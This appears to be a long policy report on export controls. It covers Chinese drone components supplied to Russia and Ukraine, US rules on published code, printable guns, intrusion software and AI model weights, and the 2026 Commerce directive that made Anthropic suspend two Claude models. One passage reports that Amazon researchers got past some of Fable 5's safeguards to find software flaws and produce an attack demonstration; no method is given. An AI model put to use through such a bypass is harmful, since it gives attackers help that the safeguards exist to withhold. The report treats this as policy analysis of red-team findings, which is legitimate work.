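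In February 2025 the EU banned exports of video-game controllers to Russia because soldiers were using them to steer drones. Britain followed in April. No end-use check could have worked, since teenagers and drone pilots buy the same gamepads, so officials banned sales to everyone in the country. The ban is easy to enforce at an EU border, but Russia can easily cope with it because most of the world's gamepads come from China.

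### Suppliers who were told

Members of the investigative group Nordsint, working with The Insider, posed as Russian buyers and told Chinese companies that the goods were for the military, so the sellers could not claim ignorance of the intended use. The group still received invoices. One manufacturer charged an average of $27.80 per kilometre for 500 50-km spools of fibre-optic cable for attack drones, a total of $695,000. Other firms offered thermal cameras, programmable chips and radar.

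Shenzhen Xingkai Technology makes a radio modem that investigators have found in Russia's long-range Geran drones. In reply to an inquiry, the company said it had "many clients in Russia" and sent stock lists from a warehouse near Moscow. *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a similar test that October. Reporters posing as a supplier to a Russian drone plant asked for 500 modems, and the company sent an invoice for $2.87 million without objecting to the military use.

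The invoices don't show that any goods were delivered. The buyers never paid, and The Insider found few of these suppliers in recent customs records, perhaps because other companies do the shipping. Some of the offers may also have been legal. The Insider says that Chinese law prohibits such sales, but the 2024 military-use ban covers unlisted drones, not spools of cable. A modem might need a licence if it meets the technical standard for drone radios.

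The conversations are still the best evidence of how much sellers fear the rules. Several sellers voiced worries, nearly always that a bank would return a payment from Russia or freeze the account. If Article 34 applied to the $2.87 million order, the fine could exceed $14 million, enough to ruin most small manufacturers, yet the maker raised no objection. Chinese sellers seem to expect frozen accounts but not visits from export officials.

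### Home-made parts

Both armies also learned to make equipment they could not reliably buy. In October 2022 the Russian arms company Almaz-Antey announced an FPV drone that many observers took for a Chinese racing model with added waterproofing. Its controller still carried the Chinese maker's branding. From 2023 Russia tried to set up local production of Autel's EVO Max 4T. But it came to rely more on imported optical fibre after Ukrainian drones knocked out the fibre plant in Saransk in April 2025. The Insider reports that Russia's imports that year equalled 10.5% of world production, compared with no more than 1% before.

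Ukraine was almost completely dependent on China at first and has since become less so. FDD (2025) cites a report in which nearly 97% of Ukrainian producers named China as a primary source of imports. China supplied 89% of Ukraine's drone-related imports by value in the first half of 2024, down from 97% in the first year of the war. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) puts reliance on Chinese components at around 38% by 2025. This lower figure can be consistent with the others because a country can buy nearly all its imported parts from China while making a growing share of its parts at home. The Snake Island Institute surveyed Ukrainian manufacturers and found them determined to localise production but still relying on grey markets and volunteer networks.

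Cost is the main obstacle to replacing Chinese drone parts. A Chinese motor costs about $70 and a Ukrainian equivalent $150, and Ukraine uses some 9,000 drones a day (DroneXL, 2026). At one motor per drone, the $80 difference would come to $720,000 a day, and most drones have at least four motors. Ukrainian motors also depend on Chinese magnets. Hood, in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, reports that Kyiv has a waiver from EU procurement rules for Chinese components. Fulco, in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, found in October 2026 that the dependence had fallen drastically but that some essential parts were still hard to replace in bulk at an affordable price.

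### American buyers

China has applied its controls more directly to American companies. In October 2024 it cut off battery supplies to Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after Skydio sold drones to Taiwan. CSIS says the company had to ration batteries until the following spring. Because the restriction applied to Skydio by name, no one had to determine how it would use the batteries.

Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reported a larger version on 22 June 2026. Chinese exporters now need special permission to send dual-use items to ten American organisations. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) adds that nobody in any country may pass Chinese-made dual-use items on to them. The list includes Red Cat Holdings and its subsidiary Teal Drones, whose Golden Eagle quadcopters went to Ukraine in small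 numbers from 2022. It also includes the motor maker Aveox and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. These last three are part of the industry that is supposed to replace Chinese motors and magnets in American drones, so listing them makes sense for a government that wants to keep its customers dependent.

From 5 August China also subjected every listed drone item bound for the United States to strict case-by-case review. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) gave the reasons as national security and non-proliferation, and said that such exports would get no simplified procedures. But *China announces countermeasures against Washington* (Wu and Leung, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called that day's measures a response to recent American steps, including a ban on imports of new Chinese drones and import restrictions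 on 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. The review applies to every buyer in the United States, dangerous or not, so a Texas crop-spraying firm that needs a listed drone gets the same scrutiny as an arms maker.

### A weak ban and a useful lever

The record suggests that end-use bans did not keep hobby drones from the front. By 2024, DJI's suspension of sales had been in place for two years and China's ban on exporting civilian drones for military use for one, yet both armies were using more drones than ever. Without the bans, the drones would probably have been cheaper and the supply steadier, but the bans were meant to stop military use, and raising the price fell well short of that. They failed for much the same reasons that screening fails in general. The drones were small, there were many buyers, and resellers stood between the factory and the soldier.

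It is harder to establish how far China deliberately used the controls as leverage. Russia has a long land border with China, a customs union with Kazakhstan and arms makers willing to pay several times the old price for cable, so some imbalance would have appeared even if Chinese officials had been neutral. But Beijing has shown with Skydio and the June list that it can cut off a chosen buyer. It has not done this to the Russian drone industry, and the undercover tests suggest that many sellers have noticed.

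China's newest rules may change this. Since 18 November 2026 exporters have needed licences for certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors, and for autopilots designed for drones. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that a department of the Central Military Commission issued the rules jointly with the Commerce Ministry and customs. *China updates UAV export controls* (Chen, 2026) describes a new middle category for finished drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can handle strong gusts. These now need only an export certificate, which the exporter gets by filing information before each shipment. This is a sensible compromise, since officials get a record of the buyer without having to judge every sale.

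The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports that some of the controlled engines power the Shahed attack drones that Russia assembles in Tatarstan. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China and said that Kyiv had given it details of the parts and their manufacturers, but that some critical components were still missing from the list. The power limit above which engines need a licence is 16 kilowatts, as it was in 2023, and the Shahed's engine produces roughly 37. On power alone, these engines should have needed a licence for three years, during which Russia built thousands of Shaheds.

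China also loses some of its leverage each time it restricts exports. Ukraine began making its own flight controllers and motors because it could not trust Chinese supply, and the American government now pays to rebuild a magnet industry for similar reasons. China can still hurt both countries by withholding magnets, which take years to replace. It has much less power over frames, simple electronics and final assembly than it had in 2022.

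## Controlling published code, design files and model weights

Customs officers can inspect shipments of drones and motors, but source code, gun designs and model weights travel as files. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so a control has to work before the file becomes public. American export law mostly does not restrict publication. The exceptions are encryption, some printable guns and, formally for 22 months, the weights of AI models that their developers were keeping private anyway.

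### The published exclusion

According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online copy of the rule, unclassified technology or software falls outside US export regulations once it is "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Publication through a public library, an open conference, a subscription that anyone can buy or a website that anyone can visit counts. A manuscript submitted to a journal also counts if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. Publishers do not have to ask permission first.

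The reasoning is partly practical, since a foreign army can read a journal in any library and requiring a licence to send a copy abroad would burden only honest people. Universities also depend on publishing freely. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish also looks like a prior restraint (a rule that people must get official permission before speaking), which courts treat with great suspicion under the First Amendment.

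The exclusion applies regardless of how dangerous the content is. According to an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) to a seller of specialist software, source code in a public library was outside the rules whatever its price. Wassenaar's lists similarly exempt software in the public domain, and the EU has copied this exemption.

### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the first version of the e-mail encryption program PGP in June 1991, and others put it on the internet. Encryption was still on the Munitions List, so in 1993 federal investigators began to look into whether Zimmermann had exported a weapon without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation, so no court decided whether putting a program on an open internet site counted as exporting it.

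Meanwhile the different rules for code on paper and code on disk had become hard to defend. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. Officials replied that anyone could export the book, but they classed a floppy disk with the same code as a munition when Karn asked about that. A federal judge upheld the decision on the disk in 1996. Control of encryption exports then moved to the Commerce Department, which kept the distinction, and the appeals court sent the case back without settling it.

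PGP's supporters used the distinction openly. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later the makers of a new version printed more than 6,000 pages of code and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned them and rebuilt the program. This was legal but laborious. The method would not work for a large AI model, because a trillion weights, printed a thousand to a page, would fill a billion pages.

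### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The majority stressed that it was ruling on source code and had not found all software to be speech.

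In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before more judges, so the panel's decision no longer counted as precedent. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Bernstein also challenged the new rules, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein faced no real threat of enforcement.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but not the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The judges also allowed the government to regulate what code does when it runs, as long as the harm is real and the restriction is no broader than necessary. They sent the case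 back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test, because the rules had just changed.

*Junger* is still good law, and it offers support both for publishing code and for restricting it. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Encryption code still gets special treatment, and once published it leaves American control only if it meets extra conditions. Since 2021 these have amounted to an e-mail notice to the government when the code uses non-standard ciphers.

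### Printable guns

The closest precedent for a control on published files concerns firearms. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted the files for a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in a few days, and then the State Department told the company to take them down. The munitions rules also exclude public information, but the department read that exclusion as covering only information released with permission. The company asked for a formal ruling on its files and waited almost two years for one.

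Defense Distributed sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to let it post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that posting the files could not be undone if the government later won, while waiting would only delay the company. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

In a 2018 settlement, the government reversed its position and agreed to let the company publish and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. Washington State and other states sued, and Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the plan within days of the files going online. In November 2019 he struck the plan down because the State Department had not properly justified its change of position. The ruling did not settle the speech question either.

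In January 2020 the administration moved most non-military firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department. Commerce's exclusion for published material would have freed the files from control, so the department added an exception for software or technology posted online that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun or its core part, the frame or receiver. General knowledge of gunsmithing remains uncontrolled. Lasnik blocked the transfer as it applied to the files, but in April 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted his order, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

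The exception has remained law through two changes of administration and a 2025 rewrite, and the August 2026 text still contains it. Thompson Hine's *BIS rescinds previous firearms interim final rule* (2025) explains that the rewrite removed crime control as a reason for restricting certain firearms items. But no court has ruled on whether the exception is constitutional, and no well-known prosecution is based on it.

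The American exception has been a weak barrier. After Lasnik's first orders, Defense Distributed sold its files to Americans, which no export rule forbids. The exception probably makes law-abiding American publishers check where their customers live, but it did not stop a hobbyist in Germany from releasing plans in 2020 for a more capable weapon, a semi-automatic carbine. Police have since seized copies of the gun in several European countries, and rebels in Myanmar have fought with it.

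### Hacking tools

The controls on hacking tools exempted published material but still affected people who repair software. In December 2013, in response to reports that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, Wassenaar's members agreed to control systems that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software". This software gets past a device's defences to take data or run somebody else's commands. The members also agreed to control the know-how for developing it.

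The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, nearly all hostile. A researcher who finds a flaw in software usually writes a short program to demonstrate it and sends that privately to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Because a private report is not published, the researcher could have needed a licence to send it, but would not have needed one to publish it. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

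The department dropped the draft, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks, and they narrowed the software entry so that it covers only tools that command and control intrusion software. The American version took effect in March 2022 with a broad licence exception for security work.

The control probably did little to limit the spyware trade. It did allow Italy to withdraw the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016, but Italy acted only after leaked e-mails had made the company's customers public.

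### The control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American control-list entry for model weights. Its preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces in part, warned that AI models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks.

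BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's ability and set the limit at 10^26 operations. That was about double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so the entry covered no existing model. The exemptions narrowed it much further.

| Model | Controlled under the 2025 rule? |
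|---|---|
| Closed, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations | No |
| Closed, above the limit and stronger than the best open-weight model | Yes |
| Closed, above the limit but weaker than the best open-weight model | No |
| Closed, built by further training of an open-weight model | Only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher |
| Open-weight, any size | No |

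Suppose a company took an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and privately added 3 × 10^25 more. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The extra training would be more than a quarter of that (2.75 × 10^25), so the new weights would have needed a licence.

Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them securely outside embargoed countries. For everyone else, BIS planned to refuse most licence applications. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn called this scope "breathtaking" and doubted that all foreign developers would know about the rule or obey it.

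BIS said it left open weights uncontrolled mainly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and because, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since a thief has little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists the two exemptions together.

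Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could have published them for everyone, including the Chinese army, without one. The rule's security guidelines, reprinted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), end by stating that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The control was aimed at theft and quiet transfers. It relied on commercial self-interest to prevent publication, since a company that has spent a fortune on private weights seldom wants to give them away.

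Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the control on model weights, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The weights entry stayed in the regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress, but this did not restore the control. Morrison Foerster report that BIS deleted the entry on 19 November 2026. There were no applications or penalties under the control, so there is no evidence on whether it would have kept any weights from anyone.

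### Chips and rented computing

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that deleted the weights entry, also restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. BIS had allowed such rentals since 2009, when it advised that selling computing power over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that BIS also doesn't count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as they can't download it. Making the program available for download abroad is an export, unless the published exclusion applies.

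The rule counts computing power as "significant" above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At the rate in Perkins Coie's article, where 790 million units equal roughly 50,000 high-end chips, the threshold is about 760 chips. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, those chips could perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years even with every chip at full speed. Linked data centres count together, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

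This is a reasonable way to slow the training of very large models, but it does not restrict running or fine-tuning a finished one. An open-weight model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. One server with eight high-end chips can hold it, and that server has about 1% of the threshold's computing power. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, which contains no controlled chip. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, so it also stays far below the limit.

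The rule matters again when somebody, perhaps an army, wants to run a model for millions of users or thousands of AI agents at once, but not when a lone attacker needs only one copy on one machine.

### Examining open weights before release

No American law requires a review before a developer posts a model's weights. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials previewed a voluntary framework to AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

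Lobbying seems to be part of the explanation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. Nvidia has an interest because it sells the chips that people use to run open models. The article objects that capable models now reach the market without any independent check, including Chinese models that many American start-ups use and American ones such as Meta's.

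A more respectable reason, as Tech Brew notes, is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, which makes a government review of them fairly pointless. This is a good argument against testing an open model's safeguards, but not against testing its abilities. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. A government tester could do the same with any model to learn what a determined user could get out of it.

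The case for blocking some releases of model weights is that a mistaken refusal can be corrected later, while a release is permanent. The Fifth Circuit made the same argument about gun files. The Centre for the Governance of AI, quoted in a CSET survey of views, argued that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models expected soon might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

Opponents of controls point first to the benefits of open models. The advocacy group CDT (2024) compares these models to open-source software, which most companies have come to depend on over three decades. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, researchers can study how a model works from the inside, and small firms need not rely on a few large suppliers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, though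 many are variants of others.

The disagreement is largely about foreign availability. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If an American control held back the strongest American open model, its abilities would stay scarce only until a developer elsewhere, most likely in China, published something comparable. An attacker needs only one copy, so a single foreign release would defeat the control. The delay may still be worth the heavy burden of the control if somebody uses it, for example to repair the software that the model could attack, but otherwise it would achieve very little.

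A compulsory American control would also face a First Amendment challenge. No court has decided whether model weights are speech. *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers read it to learn from each other. Nobody reads weights that way, so they look more like a compiled program that only a machine uses, but researchers do publish them for others to study. If a court followed *Junger*, the government would have to show that the restriction reduced a real harm, and challengers would cite the ready supply of Chinese models as evidence that it did not.

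Most of the middle positions involve waiting, with a plan for when to act. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended in 2024 that officials gather evidence on open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act if the risks crossed them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions as abilities rise, with some future weights perhaps going only to verified users. Weights restricted in this way would not be "published", so the exclusion would not cover them and sending them abroad would be an ordinary export. Few such exports would need a licence today because BIS has deleted the weights entry, but a future administration could restore the entry.

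Testing before release is much easier to justify than licensing. It takes the developer some weeks, works whether or not other countries join in, and helps defenders learn what to prepare for. Open models are the most important ones to include in a testing framework, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

### China's controls and open-source robot code

From 29 December, China's controls on legged robots raise the same problem, because they cover simulators and training software and make no exception for public code. Under China's Export Control Law, a Chinese citizen or company that provides a controlled item to a foreigner is exporting it. Posting controlled code on a website that foreigners can read could plausibly count as an export.

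Unitree publishes developer kits and training code for its robots on GitHub, an American code-sharing site. On a literal reading, its next public release of a simulator built for the Go2 would need a licence. University work is in a similar position. Ziwen Zhuang and colleagues, some of them in Shanghai, trained Unitree's small A1 robot to leap gaps and put their code online. The exemption for basic research would probably cover a paper on the method but perhaps not the training software.

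Copies that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled, and much of the important code came from outside China. The best-known training code for legged robots came from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and the widely used MuJoCo simulator belongs to Google DeepMind. General tools like MuJoCo are also not specially designed for legged robots. A foreign laboratory could continue its work without access to Chinese repositories, though with some inconvenience.

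Beijing also has a commercial reason to leave public code alone, because developers who learn on Unitree's free software tend to buy its robots. Officials will most likely apply the control to private transfers, such as a Chinese company giving its training system to a foreign rival, and ignore what is on GitHub. That guess is wrong if Unitree's public repositories stop receiving updates in January.

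## Ordering one company to withdraw a model: the US directive of June 2026

One company controls a hosted model, so a government that wants it withdrawn can write to that company without changing the law. In the United States, BIS can do this with an is-informed letter, which tells a company that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment period. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, to block sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that the letters often come before a public rule.

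In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to restrict an AI model for the first time. The letter went to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and within hours Anthropic shut down its two strongest models worldwide.

### From release to shutdown and back

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, especially against hacking, and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software.

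The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign national access. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by lawyers who had represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

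Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking passports at log-in would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that businesses had built the models into their own tools, which pass on requests from any employee or customer.

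Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "trusted partners" named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense for a control based on who the user is, because officials can vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order entirely, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

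### Disputed motives

The administration publicly attributed the order to a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of the safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X, as summarised in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Another official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

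Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to produce one demonstration of an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

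Those tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had a stake in the result. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it, and the government did not respond with technical evidence of its own. The reported weakness seems like a poor reason to cut off a model used worldwide.

Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An earlier dispute fits that reason better. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Project Glasswing in early June. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relays a Wired report that the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access, days before the letter, over alleged ties to China. SK Telecom denied having such ties, though its parent group has large business interests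 in China and, as The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes, held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. The episode may explain why officials distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners, but Anthropic had cut off SK Telecom immediately, so the dispute was over when Lutnick wrote.

Critics suspected political pressure. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also mentions reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

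OpenAI's case suggests that the directive wasn't motivated purely by a grudge against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, so officials were evidently worried about other companies' powerful models too. The government threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request of OpenAI, but if Sacks is right, Anthropic had already refused a request. However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. There isn't enough public evidence to tell how much the earlier quarrel mattered.

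### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries.

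Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item and remote use of the model as an export. Both were an awkward fit, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), because Commerce had done neither before.

Export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights fit these rules most easily because they are a file that someone can send abroad. Lutnick named the models but did not use the unenforced 2025 control on weights or identify any other item that the models were required for.

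Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as technology. That could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but it is a weak basis for stopping a Canadian office worker from getting help with a spreadsheet.

Treating remote use as an export was harder still to defend, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published three opinions that pointed the other way. In 2009 it said that renting out computing power is not an export and that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 it applied similar reasoning to foreign technicians who maintain such services. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) established that letting foreigners run a program on an American server without downloading it is not an export. This rule applied even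 to a foreign government using encryption software that it would have needed a licence to download.

The opinions still gave the government some grounds to act. In 2014 BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", and a chatbot that explains how to do something conveys information in a way that most online software does not. Under the 2009 opinion, a service can also need a licence if the provider knows it will directly help someone make missiles or chemical or biological weapons. Commerce could therefore have acted against known makers of such weapons who used Fable 5, but they are a much smaller group than all foreigners.

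The rules on foreigners inside the United States did not help much either. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights.

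The government's best counterargument is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules still don't treat object code as source code. Distillation also requires many queries, so it would be a better argument for limiting each customer's queries than for excluding every foreigner.

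The letter also covered foreign nationals everywhere, whereas Section 744.22 concerns particular countries. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (an API is the connection through which other software uses a model). If so, Anthropic could legally have kept both models running. But it had 90 minutes to decide and faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, so it switched them off.

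Congress had been working to give BIS a clearer power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that authority. BIS's November rule on rented chips is more conventional because it controls the physical chips.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and legal software built on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from control under the president's emergency economic powers. It asked the court to cancel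 the order and planned to seek an injunction.

The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. Much the same happened with encryption in 2000, when the government loosened its rules before judges could rehear Daniel Bernstein's case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

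### The terms of the withdrawal

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane object that he set no criteria for reimposing it and provided no right to a hearing or appeal.

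Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power for government tests. It added a filter that blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99% of the time, though the filter also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of weaknesses in AI safeguards. One of the four criteria is how much a weakness gives an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, which is essentially the foreign availability test applied to AI safeguards. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on that criterion.

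The directive probably also put pressure on other companies to join the testing scheme that the president had ordered on 2 June, because one company had lost its best product for 18 days. The scheme was voluntary, and the president's order ruled out compulsory licensing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. S&P Global (2026) also reports Kessler's statement that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

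### Recalling a hosted model and an open-weight one

The order showed how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model. Although Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it could withdraw the model everywhere on the day the letter came. It could then readmit selected users and add a filter before readmitting the rest.

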